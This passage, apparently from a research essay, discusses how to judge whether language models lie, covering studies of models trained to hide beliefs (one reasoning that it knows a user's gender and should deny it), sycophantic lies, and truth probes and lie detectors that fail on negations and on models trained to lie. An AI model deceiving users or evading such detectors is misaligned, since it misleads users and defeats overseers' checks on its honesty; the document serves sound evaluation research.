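On the fragmented reading, whether the model lied depends on what information was available to it when it replied to the customer. This seems the right question, but it is hard to answer. We can't treat the false reply as evidence that the information was unavailable, because then no false reply would count as a lie. Norby's objection to fragments matters in practice here, because anyone could excuse a lie by saying that the relevant fragment was inactive. Conversely, if the model warns about Inderal in a neutral conversation, we may be too quick to assume that it could also recall the danger as a sales assistant, since a long sales prompt might have prevented this.

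Two further questions help to separate the cases. One asks neutrally about Inderal, and the other asks whether Inderal is propranolol.

| Neutral answer about Inderal | Accepts the identity | Coarse-grained verdict | Fine-grained verdict | Fragmented verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Lie | Lie | Lie, if the danger was available in the sales conversation |
| Not dangerous | No | Lie | Mistake | Probably a mistake |
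| Doesn't know | Yes | Lie | Not a lie | Depends on whether the model combined the two facts |

### Belief in the context of the lie

This disagreement already appears in research on lie detection. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that context. They note that some earlier studies count a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Their standard suits the fragmented reading, and the earlier one suits the coarse-grained reading.

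To meet their standard, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, and checked that the models' written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One model believes that every user is a woman. When it translated a user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form "allée". When a user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. The translation shows only that the belief was available during translation. But before the denial, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing it, so the information was also available in the conversation where it lied.

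This method works only when a model writes down what it believes. Ren and colleagues also tried a different check. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they removed the pressure and asked it about its earlier answer. Its replies agreed with their classification 83.6% of the time. However, the follow-up question is a new condition. An admission shows that the model can recognise the falsehood afterwards, but it is weaker evidence about what knowledge was available to it when it first answered.

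A prompt can also change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. They found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. If so, a test that compared this claim with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly classify the claim as a lie.

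The roles in MASK's prompts seem easier for models to drop. When Smith and colleagues told models to stop role-playing, the models nearly always gave their real identity. But this means the models may have been only writing fiction. In one MASK example, the model is a secret agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a story would. An author who writes dialogue for a liar is not lying, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation.

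### Truth probes

A reliable probe could settle some of these cases by detecting what a model represents as true while it talks to the customer. But the probe would have to work however the claim was worded, and early probes did not. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the internal activity of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using true and false statements from several subjects. They then tested the probes on a subject left out of training and on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

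| Subject of the test | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The ranges cover three layers of the model. The additional training included the original versions of the test sentences, as well as negated sentences about the other subject.

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would have scored under 20% on the scientific facts, because it would have misjudged the negation of every sentence it had judged correctly. The actual probes scored between these two figures, so they had probably learned something other than truth.

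They also tested a method that requires closure under negation. It trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation scores that add up to 1, without revealing which is true. According to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a short version of their paper, the probes learned to meet the training requirements but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Consistency under negation is not enough to identify truth, because other properties also reverse when we add "not". For example, if most people believe a sentence, most people reject its negation, whether or not the sentence is true.

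Later probes handle negation better. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They did this at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes almost always scored false negations higher than true ones, but in the middle layers they distinguished the two well.

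Poulis and colleagues argue that the early layers are dominated by a direction that reverses for negated sentences, and later layers by one that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated sentences. This doesn't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their model. Differences in the models, the sentences or the probes must also contribute.

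Poulis and colleagues found that when they put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the direction that best separated true from false sentences about cities was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. So we can't assume that a probe trained on plain sentences will work in a conversation with a customer.

Converses can be harder for probes than negations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023, comparing them with predictions based only on a sentence's wording. Probes trained on ordinary and negated sentences about cities were right about negated sentences on Spanish–English translation 96% of the time in one model and 99% in another, while predictions from wording alone were right 50% of the time. In a second comparison, probes trained on claims that one number was larger than another were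 tested on claims that one number was smaller than another, and were right only 7% of the time in Llama 2 13B and 55% in Llama 2 70B.

The 7% is too low to come from guessing. It is roughly what we would expect from a probe that had learned to detect whether the first number was larger. When the first number is larger, "larger than" claims are true and "smaller than" claims are false.

Probes also miss some kinds of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B carried over well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Cooney and colleagues compared two kinds of probe with two other methods, one that used the probabilities of a model's answers to follow-up questions and one that had a second model read the first model's reasoning.

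When the researchers instructed 31 models to lie, all four lie-detection methods tended to work better on more capable models. On models trained to lie, the median balanced accuracy of the probes and the probability method fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. The method that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

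### Reporting the spread

Since probes can't yet settle what a model believed, a tester has to rely mainly on further questions. Five steps would deal with most of the problems above:

1. Ask the neutral question in the words of the statement under test, with the same name, language and direction.
2. Ask it again under at least one alias, and repeat it under the original name to measure noise.
3. Ask in a separate conversation whether the two names refer to the same thing, and include some false pairs.
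4. Give the model the same role without the reason to lie.
5. Report the result under each rule.

The prompted lies in Cooney and colleagues' study already follow the first step. The researchers asked the same trivia questions under neutral, honest and dishonest instructions, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under the neutral instructions. For the fourth step, the sales assistant could have the same conversation while working for a company that wants its staff to mention every risk. If the model still says that Inderal is not dangerous, the pressure to sell did not cause the denial.

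Suppose a tester puts pressure on the invented model under B for all 100 facts and gets these results:

| Neutral answers | Facts | Denials under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Right under B | 65 | 30 |
| Right only under A, and accepts that A is B | 5 | 4 |
| Right only under A, and does not accept it | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong under both | 15 | Not counted |

On the fine-grained reading, the lie rate is 30%. On the coarse-grained reading it is 46%, because all 16 denials of facts known only under A also count as lies. If we add only the four denials where the model accepts the identity, the rate is 34%. The tester should report the range from 30% to 46% and the reason for it. Most of the disputed cases involve names that the model does not connect, so they are more likely to be mistakes than lies. For truthfulness, the tester should report that the model got 80 facts right under A, 65 under B, 60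 under both and 85 under at least one.

These extra questions would double the number of responses MASK needs for a yes-or-no claim. It already needs six: one under pressure, three to the direct question and two to the related ones. The additions would be three answers under an alias, two identity questions and one conversation without the incentive. But model responses are fairly cheap. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full test at about $500 for a leading model, with ten questions about each of 2,150 facts and eight responses to each question.

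Checking the questions may take more work than running them, because people have to review the names, as they did for RABBITS. A benchmark could limit this work by asking the extra questions about a random sample of facts. With 200 facts that the model knows under the canonical name, an estimated closure rate of 75% has a standard error of about three points. That is precise enough to show whether the benchmark's usual score greatly overstates what the model can do under other names. Methods such as Gekhman and colleagues', which need 1,000 answers to every question, take too much computation for routine testing and make more sense for the few facts whose status matters most.
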